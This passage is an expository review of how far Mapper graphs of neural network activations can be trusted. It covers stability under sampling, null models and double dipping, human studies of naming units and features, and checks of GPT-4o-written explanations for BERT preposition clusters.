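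The instability of a clustering method is the average of this distance over pairs of independent samples. Because the two samples contain different points, each clustering is first extended to the other sample by giving every new point the label of the nearest original point. Belchí and colleagues generalized the distance to the overlapping clusters of a Mapper graph. Unlike the bottleneck distance, their measure depends on how many points each feature contains.

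In their experiments, instability was relatively high at settings where the graph changed structure, so they suggest choosing settings where instability has a local minimum. They also proved that, under fairly restrictive conditions, instability can become arbitrarily small with enough data. Their theory assumes that the clustering algorithm minimizes an objective function with a single best solution. TopoAct uses DBSCAN, which clusters points by density instead, so an analyst would have to measure the instability by experiment.

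Low instability is necessary for a trustworthy branch, but it does not prove that the branch is real. A very large ε puts all the vectors in each slice into one cluster, and the resulting path will look the same for nearly every sample. A systematic effect of the settings, such as weak responses merging at a fixed ε, would also recur in every sample.

### Any graph can be a Mapper graph

*Any Graph is a Mapper Graph* (Alvarado, Belton and colleagues, 2024) proves that an analyst with enough freedom to choose Mapper's settings can produce any graph from any dataset with at least as many points as the graph has edges and isolated nodes combined.

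The proof is constructive. Suppose the desired graph is a path A–B–C and the data are two points, x and y. The analyst assigns x to the edge AB and y to the edge BC. The slice for each node contains all the points on its edges, so A gets {x}, B gets {x, y} and C gets {y}. If the clustering step does not split any slice, A and B share x, B and C share y, and A and C share nothing. The Mapper graph is therefore A–B–C, whatever x and y represent.

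This lens maps the points into the graph itself, and Alvarado and colleagues call the construction "admittedly quite contrived". They also give a version in which the lens maps into three-dimensional space and the cover consists of convex sets. They show that the lens can be continuous, so requiring continuity would not exclude such constructions.

Rathore and colleagues used the L2 norm, intervals of equal length and DBSCAN in TopoAct. These choices leave much less freedom than the proof requires, so the theorem does not make TopoAct's graphs arbitrary. It does show why such restrictions matter. A graph supports an existence claim only to the extent that the analyst fixed the lens, the cover and the clustering without looking at the resulting graph.

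### Automatic settings since 2024

Several recent methods try to reduce this freedom. Oulhaj, Carrière and Michel (2024), in *Differentiable Mapper For Topological Optimization Of Data Representation*, write that users commonly build a grid of graphs and pick the best by inspection or some arbitrary criterion. They introduce what they present as the first method for choosing the lens automatically.

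An ordinary Mapper graph can change abruptly when a point crosses the end of an interval, which makes it hard to improve a lens in small steps. Oulhaj and colleagues therefore give each point a probability of belonging to an interval. The probability is 1 inside the interval and falls smoothly to 0 just outside it. They then adjust the lens gradually to reduce the average of a chosen loss, which is a score for the graph's branches, loops and pieces.

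The analyst still has to choose the loss. A loss that rewards long branches will favor lenses that produce them, possibly from noise. Testing on new data is therefore even more important for these branches than for branches found with a lens fixed in advance.

Other methods adjust the cover. *Improving Mapper's Robustness by Varying Resolution According to Lens-Space Density* (2024) varies the width of the slices with the density of the lens values. This resembles the adaptive cover that Rathore and colleagues left for future work. The user still sets the overlap, the amount of smoothing and the minimum resolution.

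Stability can also be the criterion for choosing Mapper's settings. *MOUNTAINEER* (2024), a tool for comparing explanations of machine-learning models, automatically selects settings based on how stable the resulting graph is. *Topological Data Analysis for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Customer Segmentation* (2025) applies a stability search to banking data. The search finds a region of stable settings, which guides the analyst but does not determine a single best choice.

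Such a region would suit the existence claim, because an analyst could report how much of it contains a given branch. But the problem remains unsolved in general. *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique* (2025) lists sensitivity to the settings as a major challenge and calls for more automatic methods.

### Six settings and confirmation bias

Rathore and colleagues fixed TopoAct's six combinations of overlap and ε beforehand, following the usual advice to search a grid for structures that remain stable. This limits how far a user can tune a graph. However, they present each InceptionV1 example at only one of the six combinations, so they have not yet shown that the structures in these examples are stable across the grid.

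A few good examples from TopoAct's 54 graphs are much weaker evidence than the same examples from a single graph chosen in advance. If layers without any real branches still produced a convincing one in 5 per cent of graphs, the chance of at least one convincing branch among 54 independent graphs would be 94 per cent. The actual chance is unknown, because nobody knows the true rate and TopoAct's graphs are not independent, as the six graphs of each layer use the same vectors.

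Rathore and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in users who tune the settings. They write that this bias "cannot be resolved without automatic parameter tuning", which they consider an open problem.

That is too pessimistic, because the six graphs of layer 4c contain the same 300,000 vectors, and anyone can look up the vectors of the leg and face branches in the other five. If they lie on two separate chains that leave a common node in all or most of these graphs, the fork does not depend on one setting. The search uses no names or synthesized images, so there is little room for interpretation. Rathore and colleagues have put all six sets of graphs in a public demonstration.

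Automatic tuning would not remove the bias completely either. A researcher with one automatically chosen graph per layer could still decide which branches to publish and what to call them.

### The check on the leg and face branches

Rathore and colleagues used PCA to test whether the leg and face fork was spurious. They first applied it to only the vectors in the two branches, and the leg and face vectors lay along two distinct directions. When they applied it to all 300,000 vectors of layer 4c, they saw no branches or clusters.

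Rathore and colleagues then drew the smallest box that contained all the fork's vectors and found about 86,000 vectors inside it. In a PCA plot of these vectors, the fork's vectors formed clusters separable from their neighbours. They concluded that this "confirms that the leg-face bifurcation detected by TopoAct is not spurious".

The plot showed that the vectors were close together, but DBSCAN had selected them for being close together. The same problem arises if we draw 100 numbers from a single bell curve and divide them at the median. The upper half will average about 0.8 standard deviations above the centre and the lower half about 0.8 below it. An ordinary t-test on the two halves gives a value of about 13, where anything above 2 usually counts as significant. The test therefore appears to confirm two groups in data that contain only one.

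Statisticians call this double dipping, because the analyst uses the same data to form the groups and to test them. A new sample does not solve the problem by itself, because if the analyst draws another 100 numbers and divides them at the same point, the gap will be about the same. A valid test has to compare the observed gap with the gaps that the same clustering procedure produces in data without groups.

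The plot of the two branches alone shows this problem most clearly. Two clusters from the same slice are separate because DBSCAN did not connect them, and the plot leaves out all the vectors that might lie between them.

The plot with 86,000 vectors is somewhat better evidence. PCA did not use fork membership to choose its directions, so the fork might not have been visible along them. But the vectors inside the box make up 29 per cent of the cloud, so many of them may be far from the fork. Length could also explain the separation. The fork covers a limited range of lens values, and if the main directions of the plot partly follow vector length, its vectors will be separated from longer and shorter ones. A fairer plot would include only vectors from the same slices.

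Most importantly, this plot compares the fork with its surroundings, but the existence claim also requires a gap between the leg vectors and the face vectors. A single elongated group could stand apart from its surroundings without forking.

### Null models

The missing comparison is with a null model. The analyst generates data without the structure in question, runs the whole procedure on them and counts how often similar branches appear. The procedure must include the rule for choosing ε, the selection of a branch and the PCA plot.

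| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling each channel's values among the vectors | The distribution of values in each channel | All relations between channels |
| Random directions with the original lengths | The distribution of lens values | All patterns across channels |
| A single multivariate bell curve with the same mean and covariance | Correlations between pairs of channels | Separate dense groups |
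| The same images in an untrained network | The images and the network's architecture | Everything the network learned |

Some of these models are weak tests. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so random vectors of similar length would lie far apart and DBSCAN might find few clusters or none. Real activations would look highly structured by comparison even if they formed one continuous cloud. The bell curve with the same covariance is a stronger test, because it can stretch in the same directions as the real data but has only one centre.

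An untrained network can be used to test whether a grouping was learned. If its graph also contained a fork between legs and faces, the grouping could still be real, but it would come from similarities between the images and from the architecture, so it would not be evidence of anything the network had learned.

Suppose an analyst decides to count branches of at least three nodes and builds 99 null graphs. If the real graph has more such branches than any of them, the probability of such a result under the null model is at most 1 in 100. Rathore and colleagues report that each graph took between 15 and 30 minutes on servers with at least 128 processor cores, so 99 graphs for one layer would take about two days at most. The test would show only that the graph has more branches than chance would be likely to produce, not which of them are real.

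### Comparing whole graphs

Tests with many graphs need a way to measure how much two graphs differ. Many existing distances are too slow to calculate exactly for all but small graphs. Zhou, Jenne and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Mapper Graphs of Artificial Neuron Activations*, proposed distances based on optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to turn one distribution of weight into another.

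Zhou and colleagues treat each Mapper graph as a hypergraph, in which one edge can join any number of nodes. For each pair of graphs, they calculate a distance and a probabilistic matching, which indicates how strongly each node in one graph corresponds to each node in the other. They used this method to compare the 16 convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with both random and foreground activation vectors.

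The method was developed to study changes between layers, but it could also compare graphs from different settings or samples. A small distance between two graphs would not confirm a particular branch, because the branching node between legs and faces holds so few of the vectors that the fork could disappear while most of the graph stayed the same. The matching would be more useful, because it could show where the nodes of the fork have gone.

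### A circle with outside support

The circle that Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson found in the filter weights of VGG16 has a kind of support that the leg and face branches lack. A filter that detects an edge between light and dark can have any orientation. In a 3-by-3 filter with positions x and y from −1 to 1, one simple set of weights for the angle θ is

w(x, y) = x cos θ + y sin θ.

Each filter is a point in nine-dimensional space. As θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, this point traces an exact circle of radius √6. If a network learns edge filters at all orientations, its weights should therefore contain a circle, and one can predict this without a Mapper graph.

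The circle found in natural image patches in 2008 gives a reason to expect such filters. The two findings come from different data but not from independent researchers, since Carlsson was an author of both studies. Rathore and colleagues note that the work on image patches used other topological tools, such as persistent homology.

Persistent homology needs no lens, intervals or fixed ε. It links all pairs of points closer than a distance d, fills in every triangle whose three sides are present and then raises d gradually. For 12 points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, a loop appears at d = 0.52, when neighbouring points join, and closes at d = 1.73, when triangles fill the middle, so it persists while d more than triples. A loop caused by an accidental gap usually closes much sooner, which makes it possible to recognise.

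The circle is also connected with training. According to Zhou and colleagues, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson showed that convolutional weights develop simple global structures, which change during training. If these structures were only artifacts of the Mapper settings, there would be no obvious reason for them to change as the network trains.

Nobody predicted the shape of the leg and face branches in advance or found it in other data with another method. The circle illustrates how such support could work, but only for a pattern simple enough to write as a formula. A leg has no comparable formula, so evidence that the leg branch exists has to come from repeated samples, other settings and null models.

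## Experiments on how people name clusters and read visualizations

People can misname a branch even if it recurs in every sample. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need several people to name the same nodes without knowing which branch a node belongs to or what anyone else has called it. There seems to be no such published study for Mapper graphs of image classifiers. Rathore and colleagues named their nodes themselves, and Purvine and colleagues write that they evaluated their graphs largely by qualitative comparison. The evidence about readers therefore comes from studies of related visualizations, mainly heat maps and pictures of single channels.

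### Five people naming parts of birds

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, asked five people to group and name the activations of a network that recognizes bird species. The study used 691 photographs of 12 species. The layer studied has 4,096 values, too many to inspect, so for each species the researchers trained a small additional network that reproduces the classifier's score from only five values. For each photograph, they kept the fewest values that together supplied at least 90 per cent of the evidence for the species, and made a heat map for each value showing which part of the photograph produced it. This gave 1,502 heat maps, about two per photograph.

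Each person saw all the heat maps for a species together, sorted them into groups and named the groups. People could leave heat maps out. Unlike TopoAct's users, they could see where in the photograph the response came from, and formed the groups themselves instead of receiving clusters from an algorithm.

For most species, the five people left roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the heat maps unnamed. Most photographs had at least one named heat map, but most of the people named every heat map for fewer than half the photographs. Some of the unnamed heat maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or a piece of background with no clear meaning. Others made sense but resembled too few other heat maps to form a group.

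The five people largely agreed on which heat maps to name. The most common outcome for a heat map was that all five named it, and the second most common was that none did. On average, two people both named 79 per cent of the heat maps that at least one of them had named. The published Mapper readings do not report how many nodes the researchers tried and failed to name.

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also measured whether people formed the same groups. In the strict version of the measure, each group can match at most one of the other person's groups, and the score is the share of heat maps named by both people that fall into matched groups. This score averaged 78 per cent, with species averages from 69 to 96 per cent. A looser version, which averaged 91 per cent, allows one group to match several, as when one person's "head" covers another's "eye" and "beak".

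In one example, the strict matching kept one person's "wing", "eye" and "beak" and paired them with the other's "open wing", "eye" and "nose". These pairs covered 42 of the 56 heat maps that both people had named, or 75 per cent. The calculation ignores the words, so two people who form the same group count as agreeing even if one calls it "beak" and the other "nose".

The scores also include agreement by chance. For one species, the black-capped vireo, "eye" was the whole explanation for more than 88 per cent of the predictions. Two people who each put a random 88 per cent of the heat maps into one group and the rest into another would agree on about 79 per cent of them (0.88² + 0.12²). The measured strict agreement for the vireo was 86 per cent, only about 7 points higher.

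### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two people who choose from the same list of labels. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree. The expected share, p_e, is how often they would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative if two people disagree more than chance would predict.

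Suppose two readers label the same 20 nodes as "leg" or "face":

| | Reader B: leg | Reader B: face |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: leg | 12 | 3 |
| Reader A: face | 3 | 2 |

The two readers agree on 14 of the 20 nodes, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.70. Each reader uses "leg" for 15 nodes and "face" for 5, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. Kappa is then 0.075 / 0.375, or 0.20. If both readers had used each name ten times and still agreed on 14 nodes, p_e would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.40. The same 70 per cent agreement can therefore be close to chance or well above it.

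*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying how AI models work internally, lists kappa as a way to measure whether people interpret an explanation consistently. When readers write their own names, someone must first decide whether "leg" and "paw" count as the same label, and that decision can change kappa considerably.

### Predicting a unit's response

Kappa measures consistency, but a prediction test can show whether readers are right, because their predictions can be checked against the network's actual responses. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict the response of a unit in InceptionV1, where a unit is one channel averaged over all positions in the image.

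In the main version of the task, a participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and the participant tries to pick the one that activates the unit more strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The reference images are either photographs or images synthesized with the method of Olah and colleagues.

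Participants did better with photographs, and in the first experiment they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. In the second experiment, people with experience of convolutional networks did no better than people without it. Participants scored slightly higher on units that Olah and colleagues had selected as interpretable than on randomly selected ones, but the difference was not significant.

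Olah and colleagues argued that synthesized images are useful because they isolate causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with a different task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square, placed where it reduced the unit's response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that produced the stronger response. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eye rather than its whole face should choose the copy in which the eye is visible.

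Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task with two new photographs again in a larger comparison, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested 767 units from nine networks, and about 30 people saw each unit.

| Experiment | Participants | Correct without reference images | Correct with synthesized images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
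| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 23 | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares | 323 | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, nine networks | Over 1,900 | Not tested | Lower than with photographs for every network | About 80% |

People who saw no reference images in the covered-squares task still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time, so 50 per cent is too low a baseline for judging the scores. The synthesized images added only 7 percentage points. Simple rules did almost as well as people with reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63 per cent of the time, as was always choosing the one whose covered area had less contrast. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage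 points higher than the other participants.

The scores of around 80 per cent also depend on easy questions. With two options, a person who guesses whenever they don't know the answer must know it 60 per cent of the time to score 80 per cent. In the 2023 experiment, readers reached these scores only on photographs from the extreme ends of a unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced these with photographs from slightly further in, at the 99th percentile. Scores fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthesized images, because readers had learned little about how the unit behaves outside its strongest examples.

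### Tests without human readers and without two choices

Tests with human participants are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that having people test all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes one automated substitute, in which a model takes the two-choice test.

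Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a program that scores how interpretable a unit is without human participants. It measures how similar each new photograph is to the unit's strongly and weakly activating reference images, using an image-similarity measure fitted to human judgements. From these similarities it calculates the probability of correctly choosing the new photograph that strongly activates the unit, then averages this probability over 20 tasks for each unit.

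The program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores across units, close to the limit of about 0.82 that random variation in the human scores would impose on even a perfect measure. The researchers also used the program to select the easiest and hardest units of two networks, then tested 236 people, who scored highest on the units selected as easiest and lowest on those selected as hardest. The program is therefore a good substitute for people on this task, but any faults in the task also affect the program's scores.

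Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, identified one such fault. They repeated the two-choice task, keeping the weakly activating images but replacing the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what activates it. Participants should have done no better than guessing, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

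Colin and colleagues' explanation is that people can rule out the photograph that resembles the weakly activating images without knowing what the unit responds to. This also affects comparisons between networks. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the vision transformer 80 per cent, but the transformer was about 27 points above the score people achieve with uninformative images, while ResNet-50 was about 23 points above it.

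Colin and colleagues therefore designed tests that readers could not answer by ruling out a second option. They used sparse autoencoders, which express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list, and called each direction a feature. Readers saw a synthesized image, nine strongly activating photographs and heat maps showing where the feature responded. One group then looked at a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to respond. Another group described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people to features from six vision transformers.

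The median scores of the six networks ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a click on the strongest response. Colin and colleagues also measured how similar different people's descriptions were and, separately, used CLIP to score how well each description fitted image crops around the strongest responses. The median CLIP scores were between 0.253 and 0.274, while mismatched descriptions average 0.19. The descriptions therefore fitted better than chance, but CLIP may share some of the readers' mistakes, such as naming an object when its background would fit better.

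Readers' confidence predicted these results poorly. Their average confidence was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68, but that network had the lowest click scores and the least agreement between descriptions. Readers did better with networks whose features respond in small regions of the image, which gives them a clearer place to look. The correlation between how localized a network's features were and its click scores was 0.91, but the sample was only six networks.

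More accurate networks were not more readable either. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between classification accuracy and any of their measures across the six networks. Zimmermann and colleagues used the automated test to compare 835 networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to have less readable units. High accuracy in a network, or clear class separation in a Mapper graph, is therefore no reason to expect people to name its parts correctly.

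### Synthesized images that mislead

A careful reader can also reach a wrong conclusion because the image is misleading. According to Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable.

For example, suppose the same synthesized image produces a response of 10 in two units. The first unit responds to photographs of fur with 8 and to photographs of spoons with 1, and the second does the reverse. If 10 is the maximum for both units, the procedure may return the same image for both, and nobody could tell from it which unit responds more strongly to fur. Zimmermann and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that knowing where a function is largest is usually not enough to describe it.

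The constraints that make synthesized images readable also favour natural-looking structure, so part of what a reader recognizes may come from the constraints. Borowski and colleagues had expected synthesized images to outperform photographs, their simple baseline, and were surprised when the photographs did much better.

### How readers come to share a mistake

If several people independently call a node "leg", the name seems more credible, but how much more depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose two people each answer 67 per cent of two-choice questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 11 per cent of the questions, and they will agree on about 56 per cent. If they agree on 70 per cent, both must be wrong on 18 per cent. Kappa is then 0.40 rather than about 0.12, although neither person is more accurate.

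In the covered-squares experiment, kappa between participants did not exceed 0.40, and people who saw only synthesized images were relatively inconsistent with each other. Participants' choices agreed most closely with those of a program that predicts where people look in a photograph and picks the copy in which that area is visible. Some of the agreement between readers may therefore come from people tending to look at the same places rather than from knowledge about the unit. For one unit, participants scored clearly below 50 per cent, so they tended to make the same wrong choice.

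Similar influences affect the names people give. Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, grouped the channels of a VGG16 network that responded to the same region of an image. They asked 210 people, mostly computer engineering students, to label the 1,954 resulting regions. The researchers expected people who saw the whole photograph to write "soccer field" for a region that contained only grass, so they hid everything outside the region. Participants could uncover more if they needed help.

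The labels came from a game in which people first guessed the class of the image and then named the features that had helped them, so the class influenced the labels. In a picture of a church, one region covered mostly sky, but its most frequent labels included "steeple" and "cross". People look for steeples when they are trying to recognize a church, so more players would probably have produced more votes for "steeple".

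Bianchi and colleagues later asked 165 people to rate these labelled explanations from 1 to 7, and the average for trustworthiness was 5.74. Such ratings measure how people feel about an explanation, not whether the label "steeple" is correct.

The class names that TopoAct displays probably have the same influence. Every user also sees the same few photographs for a node, so users could agree perfectly even if those photographs were unrepresentative. If each reader saw a different random sample, their agreement would be evidence about more of the node. For the branching node of the leg and face fork, five readers with fifteen different photographs each would cover 75 of the 381 vectors, or about 20 per cent. Different samples would still not help if nearly all the photographs had the same misleading property, such as grass behind every dog.

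### From single units to Mapper nodes

People probably confidently give many Mapper nodes wrong names, as they do with units. The percentages measured for units do not apply to nodes, because the two differ in ways that affect the tests.

An experimenter can look up which of two images a unit responds to more strongly, because the unit gives every image a number, but a Mapper node only has members. The experimenter can still keep the finished graph fixed and assign a new activation vector to any node that has a core point within ε of it in the same slice. A reader who knows only the node's proposed name would then see the part of the photograph in the vector's receptive field and predict whether the vector belongs to the node. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar task for features from sparse autoencoders, in which participants named a feature from five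 photographs and then predicted how strongly it would respond at each of 16 positions in new photographs.

The control experiment by Colin and colleagues suggests that such a test could overstate what readers recognize in the leg and face branches. If every question offers one vector from each branch, a reader who recognizes only faces can answer every question correctly by calling the other vector "leg". To test the "leg" label, the experimenter would have to include vectors of similar length from elsewhere in the layer and allow the answer "neither".

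A test can also work without asking people to name clusters. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, lists a task in which people find an outlier, called an intruder, in a set of examples. For a Mapper node, the set could contain five image crops from the node and one from another node in the same slice. A person who guessed would find the intruder one time in six, and would have about a 1 in 90 chance of finding eight or more intruders in 20 sets.

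Readers do not see or choose a name, so nobody's earlier interpretation can influence them. A wig among five horses is an easy intruder to spot whatever the network has learned, so the crops should come from the same classes where possible. Success would show that the node's members visibly share something, but not that "leg" is the right word for it.

*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) uses groups of images instead of single images, which is closer to how people read a Mapper node. Participants saw a target group of 24 images and chose which of two other groups matched it. For a Mapper graph, the target could be half of a node's images, and the options could be the other half and a group from a different branch. The experiment also included an untrained network. Including one in a Mapper study would show how often people find a common theme in groups that do not come from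 learning.

The advantage of photographs over synthesized images may be smaller for nodes than for units. In the experiments on units, the response was an average over the whole image, while each vector in a node comes from one unmarked position in an image. TopoAct's averaged activation images also differ in kind from the images people have been tested on. No published experiment seems to have measured how well people read them, although the names "leg", "wheel" and "tread" depend on them.

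The sharp drop in scores for less extreme photographs may also be smaller for nodes than for units, because a unit's reference images are its strongest examples, while TopoAct's examples may be more typical, at least of the node's three most frequent classes. To test this, an experiment would have to compare predictions for vectors from those classes with predictions for the node's other vectors.

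Such an experiment would not need specialists, since Borowski and colleagues found no advantage for experts, but its participants would ideally have had no part in building the graphs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model (2025)* reports recruiting 16 students without specialized knowledge to rate features, to reduce possible bias from the researchers. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, participants took 25 minutes on average to name and predict two features. At that rate, five people would each need a little over four hours to test 20 Mapper nodes.

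## Expert and automated readings of Mapper graphs of language models

Each point in a Mapper graph of a language model comes from one word in a known sentence, so a reader can see exactly where it came from, unlike with TopoAct's photographs. Sentences are also easier to edit than photographs, and researchers have recently used this to have one language model explain another's graph and check the explanations on reworded sentences.

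### Two meanings of "in"

Rathore and colleagues also applied TopoAct to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer uses the text on both sides of a token to compute that token's activation vector, so the same word has different vectors in different sentences. Rathore and colleagues used 81,857 tokens from the GUM corpus, a collection of English texts with linguistic annotations, and read the graphs with one language researcher.

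One of their readings is a split between "in" for time, as in "in March", and "in" for place, as in "in Paris". This reading is easier to check than the "leg" and "face" readings because linguists had already classified prepositions by meaning, independently of BERT. Someone who has not seen the graph can label each "in" by the linguists' criteria, then count the labels on each side of the split.

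Even a perfect match would leave another possible name for the split. "In" often comes before a month or year when it refers to time, and before a place name when it refers to location. BERT's vector for "in" depends on the surrounding words, so the split might separate uses near dates from uses near place names. Phrases such as "the guests in 204" and "back in a moment" would help to decide between the two names, because the first uses a number for a place and the second refers to time without a date.

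Other readings cannot be checked against such a classification. *Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) describes one TopoAct branch as containing words related to water, ranging from the sea to olive oil in a pan. Oil is not water, so "liquid" may be a better name.

TopoBERT, a later tool, also relied on experts to read the sentences. Yan and colleagues consider this too slow for graphs with thousands of tokens, so they designed Explainable Mapper to do part of the reading automatically.

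### Nodes, edges, paths, components and trajectories

Explainable Mapper offers explanations for five kinds of element, including the nodes, edges, paths and components of a Mapper graph. A path is the shortest chain of nodes between two nodes that the user selects, and a component is a separate piece of the graph. Yan and colleagues left out loops because earlier research had shown that small ones can be artifacts.

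A trajectory is a series of sentences that leads from a sentence in one node to a sentence in another, ideally by changing one word at a time. All the sentences normally contain the same focus word, the word whose vector the user is studying. The tool runs each new sentence through the model and finds the data point nearest to the focus word's new vector, within ε and in the same interval of the lens. It then places the sentence on that point's node or edge without changing the graph.

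The main case study uses a BERT model that Yan and colleagues trained further to sort prepositions by meaning. The data contain 4,282 tokens and 41 labels, called supersense roles, such as "Time" and "Topic". Yan and colleagues built a graph for each of BERT's 12 layers, using the L2 norm as the lens.

### How GPT-4o writes and checks an explanation

To explain a node, the tool sends the node's tokens and their sentences to the language model GPT-4o. It prompts GPT-4o to describe the common patterns in at most 50 words and then give three keywords. For an edge, the tool sends the members that the two nodes share and the members that only one has. For a path, it sends the members of each node in order. GPT-4o can also compare two nodes or two components.

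The tool then checks the explanation in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes five new versions of each sentence. It either rephrases the sentence or changes one word, but keeps the focus word.
2. The tool computes the focus word's vector in each new version. It keeps a version only if this vector's average distance from the node's members is smaller than the average distance between the members themselves.
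3. GPT-4o receives the new sentences with the original prompt and writes a second explanation.
4. A small language model, MiniLM, converts both explanations into vectors u and v. The consistency score is the cosine of the angle between them, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Yan and colleagues say the score measures robustness, not correctness.

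### The path of "since"

"Since" can refer to time, as in "since Monday", or to a cause, as in "since you asked". In layer 1, the graph mixes the two uses. In layer 6, they lie along a path with temporal uses at one end and causal uses at the other. By layer 12, "since" appears in three separate components, together with other words that have the same labels. GPT-4o's explanation of the layer 6 path was that "since" first marks events after a point in time and then shifts towards causes and conditions. This explanation had a consistency score of 0.8.

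The supersense labels best support this reading, because they are independent of GPT-4o's explanation and change along the path in the same way. However, as with the class branches of ResNet-18, their separation in the last layer is unsurprising, because the model was trained to predict them. Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues also state in the supplement to *Explainable Mapper* that the vectors come from tokens in the training set. A graph of BERT before the extra training would show whether the path in layer 6 was already there.

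The path has no inherent direction. In the first version of *Explainable Mapper*, from July 2025, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues describe the labels as changing from temporal to causal, and in the 2026 text from causal to temporal. The reversal does not affect the evidence for the two uses, but for paths they prompt GPT-4o to describe how word usage "evolves across clusters of sentences over time". All the vectors in the graph come from one layer of a trained model, so the path does not show change over time. The prompt also encourages GPT-4o to find a progression, which it might do for any series of nodes. Giving it the same nodes in random order would test this.

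A trajectory between the two ends of the path provides better evidence. GPT-4o wrote a series of sentences in which "since" has a causal meaning up to sentence 9 and a temporal meaning in sentences 10 and 11. Between sentences 9 and 10, the trajectory moved from a node with mixed labels to one with only temporal labels. These sentences were new to the graph, so they could have landed elsewhere and contradicted the reading. But this is only one trajectory, and other words changed along with the meaning of "since".

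### A trajectory that refuted an explanation

In layer 12, tokens with the label "EndTime" formed two components, and Yan and colleagues chose one node from each, both containing only the word "until". GPT-4o's proposed explanation was that the nodes differed in their use of precise times. Yan and colleagues rejected this explanation because sentences 9 and 10 of a trajectory contained precise times but still belonged with the second node.

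They noticed instead that "until" came early in sentences 1 to 8 and near the end in sentences 9 to 13, and suggested that its position might matter. In the later supplement, a different trajectory between two "EndTime" components crossed over when "have to" appeared. Each explanation fits the trajectory it came from. Choosing between them requires sentences that vary one property at a time, such as "We waited until noon" with and without a long introductory phrase. The same pairs could then be repeated with "have to".

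In the "until" case, Yan and colleagues used a trajectory to refute an explanation written by GPT-4o. They inspected the sentences themselves because the tool has no automatic check for trajectories.

### What a high consistency score leaves open

If GPT-4o gives a similar explanation after the sentences are reworded, the explanation is less likely to have come from one unusual phrase or a one-off error. It may still not identify the property that groups the vectors.

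If somebody slightly edited all 400 photographs of dogs on grass but left the dogs and the grass in place, a person who had named the node "dog" would probably do so again, even if the grass had produced the cluster. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning has the same limitation, because its topic, tense and grammar may all stay the same, and any of them could be the real reason for the cluster.

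The tool also discards the most informative sentences. If an explanation says that a node contains temporal uses of "since", a new temporal sentence outside the node is evidence against the explanation, or at least shows that it is incomplete. The second explanation does not account for such sentences. A stricter check would report how many new sentences with the named property stay in the node, and how many without it do.

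The tool also decides which sentences to keep by a different rule from the one Mapper uses for clustering. Suppose six members of a node lie in a straight line, spaced 1 apart, and ε is 1. The average distance between two members is 2.33. The first member's average distance to all six, counting itself, is 2.5, so the tool would discard even an exact copy of it. A vector 1.5 to the side of the line's midpoint has an average distance of 2.21, so the tool would keep it, although DBSCAN would not connect it to the line because its nearest member is 1.58 away. For long, thin clusters, the second explanation may therefore mainly describe the middle.

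GPT-4o writes the first explanation, the new sentences and the second explanation. If it tends to overlook word order, it may do so in both explanations, and the score will be high because they share the mistake. A different language model could write the second explanation, but models trained on similar text may share some mistakes. A prediction test like the one proposed for human readers would be better. The checking model would receive only the explanation and the new sentences.

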